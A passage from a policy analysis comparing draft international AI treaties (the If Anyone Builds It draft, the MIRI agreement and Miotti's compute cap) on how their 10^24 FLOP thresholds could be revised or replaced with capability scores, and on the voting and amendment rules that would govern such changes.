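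Neither measurement change altered the commitment on yield, because an explosion releases the same energy however observers estimate it. Training compute also has one correct value once the parties agree on which operations count. Replacing developers' own reports with chip records, for example, would not change which models the threshold covers.

A capability score is different because it does not exist apart from the test that produces it. As with Anthropic's autonomy tasks, a model may reach the pass mark with ten tries at each task and miss it with one, and neither result is a measurement error. A government that changed the number of tries could call this an improvement in measurement, like the CIA's correction, but it would change which models the duties apply to. In this respect the change would be closer to replacing yield with magnitude, and the other parties could reasonably expect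 to be asked first.

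## Draft AI treaties and their clauses on changing thresholds

As of late November 2026, no binding agreement between states appears to set a numerical threshold for AI. The EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP applies in 27 countries, but it comes from EU legislation rather than an AI treaty. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which the EU, Britain and the United States have signed, contains no compute figure or test score. President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Press reports of its terms mention internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but no compute limit or minimum test score.

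The United States and China have discussed AI risks without announcing any numbers. In September 2026 they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

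Shared testing methods would help governments that wanted a capability threshold, because scores are hard to compare without a common procedure. But neither government appears to have proposed such a threshold. For now, clauses on changing an international AI threshold exist only in drafts by researchers and campaigners.

### The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building an AI much smarter than people would lead to human extinction. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which governments would prevent anyone from building one. The drafters say they don't know international law well, and they call their numbers guesses. But the draft is detailed enough to check whether changing a threshold's metric would require renegotiation.

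Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP begins, the developer's government must report it to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which can refuse it. Smaller runs need no approval.

The agency has a conference in which every state has one vote, an Executive Council of 15 states, and a technical secretariat under a Director-General. Article IV lets the secretariat modify "these thresholds" through the procedure in Article III, under which the secretariat proposes a change and the Council tries to reach consensus. If it has not done so within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting can adopt the change. The quorum is ten, so six governments could change the limit for every party. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always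 have seats on the Executive Council, but they have no veto. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can change "FLOP thresholds" with immediate effect for thirty days.

The Council needs a larger majority to exempt one activity than to change the rule for everyone, which the drafters probably did not intend. With all 15 members voting, letting medical developers exceed 10^24 FLOP takes ten votes, because exemptions require two-thirds, while raising the limit to 10^25 FLOP for all developers takes eight.

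### Replacing FLOP with a score, article by article

Suppose the secretariat wants to replace the limit of 10^24 FLOP with a limit of 60 on a test of dangerous abilities. Model P takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and would score 65. Model Q takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would score 50. The treaty as drafted bans Q and allows P if the agency approves the run. The new metric would reverse this, much as the score from Hobbhahn and colleagues would for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

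To change the metric, the secretariat would have to start with Article II, which defines FLOP as the measure of a training run's size. Under the same article, if a developer breaks the limits in Article IV without the agency's authorisation, the other parties must presume that it is trying to create superintelligence. At present a developer can avoid this by counting operations. If the limit were a score, a developer could carry out a small, unreported training run of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, find that the model scored 61, and trigger the presumption by accident.

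Replacing FLOP with a score would require changing more than the number in Article IV, because the article prohibits training runs and a score describes a finished model. Governments must report a run before it starts, so the secretariat would have to keep FLOP for reporting or rely on forecast scores. It would also have to decide whether developers could still train models below 10^22 FLOP without asking anyone.

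Article V requires governments to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer could hardly use an unmonitored cluster to break the ban. That reasoning fails if the ban is defined by a score instead. If better algorithms made it possible to reach a score of 60 with a tenth as many operations, the same chips could produce a banned model in 73 days. The agency would have to keep revising the chip limit as well.

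Article XIII lets the agency test models that developers have trained within the limits. The agency uses the results to help decide whether the thresholds need revising, and it can update its testing methods without a Council vote. This is reasonable while the tests only supply evidence. But if a test score became the threshold, officials could change which models the treaty bans by changing the test procedure, without a vote by any government.

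### Whether the switch needs an amendment

Article XIV of the If Anyone Builds It draft lets the secretariat change "specific definitions and implementation methods" with a majority of the Council. "Fundamental revisions to the purposes" of the articles require an amendment. A government that wanted to switch from FLOP to the score could argue that the treaty's purpose under Article I is to prevent superintelligence, and that counting FLOP is only a method. Article IV lets the secretariat modify "these thresholds" and doesn't require them to stay in FLOP. The government could also argue, as under the EU's AI Act, that keeping a metric that no longer worked would defeat the treaty's purpose.

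Article XIV defines amendments as revisions to "the main body and Articles", where the FLOP limits are. That definition alone does not show that changing the metric requires an amendment, because the numbers are there too and the secretariat may plainly change those without one. The wording of Article III is better evidence. It gives the Director-General emergency power over "FLOP thresholds", which suggests that the drafters expected the number to change and the unit to stay. Article XIII also describes evaluations as evidence for revising the thresholds, which would be odd if a test result could itself be the threshold.

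The opponent's best argument is that Article IV is meant to stop a dangerous model before anyone has trained it. A score is available only after training, so the switch would give up that purpose even if it served the general aim in Article I. On balance, replacing FLOP in the ban looks like an amendment.

The secretariat could still use a score without changing the treaty. Article IV lets the agency pause a reported run if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The secretariat could announce that it treats a score of 60 as worrisome. It could then pause model P's training if an early version reached that score, while Q would remain banned because of its compute. The score could add a restriction on runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP but could not lift the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP.

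### Unclear rules on acceptance

The If Anyone Builds It draft does not name anyone to decide whether a change is technical. Under Article XI, a party can take a dispute over the treaty's implementation to the Executive Council, so the majority that adopted the new metric would also judge whether it had the power to do so.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, has a fuller procedure. According to FAS, its Director-General has 60 days to assess how a proposed change would affect the treaty, and its Executive Council must examine whether the change is technical or administrative. If a state objects to the Council's recommendation, the conference of all the parties decides the matter, including whether the change counts as technical or administrative.

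The size of the majority in the AI draft is also uncertain. Article III requires a majority of the members present and voting, which could be six states. Article XIV refers to "a majority vote from the Executive Council", which could mean eight of the 15.

Article XIV contains two rules for amendments that are hard to reconcile. One requires all parties to accept an amendment, "with no negative votes". Under the other, a change counts as approved if the Council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days. If the second rule is a shortcut for amendments, a government whose legislature needs six months to consider the new metric must reject it within the 90 days or be bound by it. In the United States, that could reopen the old dispute over the Senate's consent.

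The 90-day rule might instead apply to technical changes, as a very similar rule does in the nuclear test ban treaty. But then a single state could block a change that six states can adopt under Article III. The drafters may have merged two procedures that are separate in the test ban treaty.

Negotiators could also change who votes on the limit of 10^24 FLOP by moving it to an annex. The drafters expect a real treaty to leave many such details to annexes, which the conference of all parties revises on the Council's recommendation. If the limit were in an annex, six governments might no longer be able to change it alone.

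A state that loses the vote cannot opt out of the new threshold. Under Article XV, it can leave the treaty on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must then hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to the agency's control or make them permanently inoperable. Even after it leaves, other states may use sabotage or military strikes as a last resort if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Because of the presumption in Article II, a party could face such measures under a new metric for training that was lawful when it joined.

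### An agreement run by the United States and China

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have drafted a similar text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three FLOP limits but leaves decisions about them to two governments. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China and act by consensus, so either could veto a change that the agreement's technical body proposed. Other states would have no vote on thresholds. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can respond faster if fewer governments have to approve a change.

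One draft treaty defines the "Strict Threshold" as the amount of training computation, measured in FLOP, above which training is prohibited, and sets it at 10^24 in a separate sentence. The technical body may propose changes to "technical definitions". If that power covers the whole definition, the two governments could replace FLOP with a score by agreeing between themselves, and every other party would have to follow. As under the book's treaty, a smaller state could object that the emergency power mentions only "FLOP thresholds".

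The two governments would have less need for a new metric than most regulators do. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing each run above 10^22 FLOP, so either government could already stop a run it thought would produce too capable a model. Developers may also use only approved training techniques for these runs. If this rule keeps out new algorithms, a given amount of compute will keep producing roughly the same capability, and the FLOP limit will go out of date more slowly.

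MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of metric and levels. The researchers would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a test after training might come too late to contain a dangerous model, and a developer could cross a capability limit by mistake.

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so MIRI chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, well below the largest existing models. A run of that size costs about $1 million. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, about five times as much. The lower limit of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists should not reach it by accident. A ban with a higher threshold would have been easier to enforce, since a run on 100,000 chips is harder to hide than one on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

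They also accounted for delay, since they expected any agreement to take one or two years while algorithms kept improving. They estimated that the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year. At that rate, after two years the limit would permit new models at least as capable as DeepSeek-R1.

### The global compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a ban above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21. It provides the best argument for changing the metric without an amendment, because its thresholds are "initially" based on compute, which "serve[s] as a proxy" for capabilities, and the parties recognise that their definitions are imperfect and will change over time. A government could argue that every party knew when it joined that the compute metric might be temporary.

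The draft is much less clear about who could make the change. The parties would review the thresholds at a conference at least once a year, but the draft has no voting rule. A future agency would be responsible for "adjusting" them, but the parties promise only to negotiate about creating it. Until the agency exists, the safest course would be an ordinary amendment under the Vienna Convention, though this could leave two thresholds in force at once.

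Miotti's draft treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however much compute they need, so it already contains a capability limit with no numerical threshold. Another article allows states to regulate AI domestically by benchmark performance or dangerous capabilities. A state could therefore add a benchmark score to its own law without consulting the others, but it would still have to enforce the compute ban.

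All three drafts use the figure of 10^24 FLOP, but they also count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train mostly with shorter ones. Read literally, the definition would leave out nearly all of a modern training run. The other two drafts convert operations to their 16-bit equivalent or count them as they are, whichever gives the higher figure. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations counts as 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP under these two drafts. They would ban that run, while Miotti's would allow it subject to regulation.

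| Draft | Metric and level | Who may change the threshold | Required vote | Can a state avoid a change it opposes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Training compute: ban above 10^24 FLOP, reporting from 10^22 | Secretariat and Executive Council for the level; probably all parties for the metric | A Council majority if consensus fails; no party against an amendment | No opt-out from a Council decision; a state can leave after 12 months but must give up large chip clusters |
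| Scher and colleagues | The same | A technical body proposes changes; the United States and China decide | Both governments | Those two can each veto it; other parties have no vote |
| Miotti | Training compute: ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation from 10^21 | A future agency, with yearly reviews by the parties | Not stated | No opt-out clause; a state can leave after six months |

### Proposals that combine compute with audits or tests

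*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold must submit to audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes could update their tests without changing the threshold, because compute would determine only which developers are audited. But a model as efficient as DeepSeek-V3 might use too little compute to be audited.

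Earlier proposals described in the same review differ widely. One would move all development above 10^23 FLOP to a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Another would give an international consortium sole control of development from 10^24 FLOP. A third, by Cass-Beggs and others, sets thresholds by risk instead of compute. It would move development to a joint laboratory above a "tolerable" level of risk and prohibit it above an "unacceptable" one. Its parties could change the test they use for risk without changing the treaty's wording, but they would first have to agree on who judges the risk.

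*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a "pause button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments halt large training runs. It keeps compute as the metric and uses evaluations to adjust the limit. For example, if a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP turned out to have a dangerous ability, regulators could lower the limit below that figure. Most revision clauses plainly allow this kind of change in level. However, regulators would still have to decide which test results justified lowering the limit, and by how much, so governments could argue about tests much as they would over a capability threshold.

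### Thresholds indexed to the frontier

Negotiators could also write a formula that adjusts the threshold automatically, such as setting it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a much steadier number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year.

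These changes don't require a vote, but a single developer can cause them. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25, and covers a rival's model trained with 10^26. If the leading company then uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and no longer covers the rival's model, although it is as capable as before. The Swiss delegate at Warsaw objected to using the French franc for a similar reason. Developers also often keep their compute figures secret, so a government might not know what the threshold was.

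A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run suits a reporting duty better than a ban. If governments banned all runs above that threshold, nobody could lawfully set a new record and the threshold would stop moving. Governments that wanted to freeze AI at its present level could instead ban any model more capable than the best one on the day they signed. MIRI considers such a freeze but prefers to allow whatever AI is safe. It still recommends keeping new models below today's frontier as a precaution, because nobody knows where the danger begins. A ban based on the best existing model would need a capability score from the start and an agreed way to replace saturated tests.

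### How easy revision should be

The argument for easy revision is that algorithms may improve faster than governments can ratify amendments. If every party had to approve a change, the treaty could be out of date before its first amendment took effect. Under the two drafts with emergency powers, the Director-General could lower the limit the same day.

The argument against such clauses is that governments may not join if others can later redefine what they have promised. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran reported in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A government with that view would be unlikely to let six others decide which models its companies may train. The Montreal Protocol's parties accepted adjustments by majority vote, but they could replace most of the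 gases, and a state that lost a vote did not risk a military strike.

A veto for the United States and China would remove that objection only for those two governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests, but leave open which of them would get seats on the Council. Each new seat would add a veto and make the threshold harder to change. The number of parties matters even without vetoes. In *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, Bélanger and Morin (2024) note that treaties with amendment procedures typically have several parties, so each amendment affects more states.

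Making a threshold easy to revise could also weaken the protection that led cautious governments to join. Under the book's treaty, the six votes that could lower the limit to 10^23 FLOP could also raise it to 10^26, or replace it with a test that most models pass. Drafters could require a larger majority to loosen a threshold than to tighten it. Miotti includes a similar condition, allowing the future agency to lift the ban only on compelling evidence that it can build and use such systems safely. But a change of metric can ban one model and release another, as with P and Q, so the larger-majority rule would not determine which majority the change needed.
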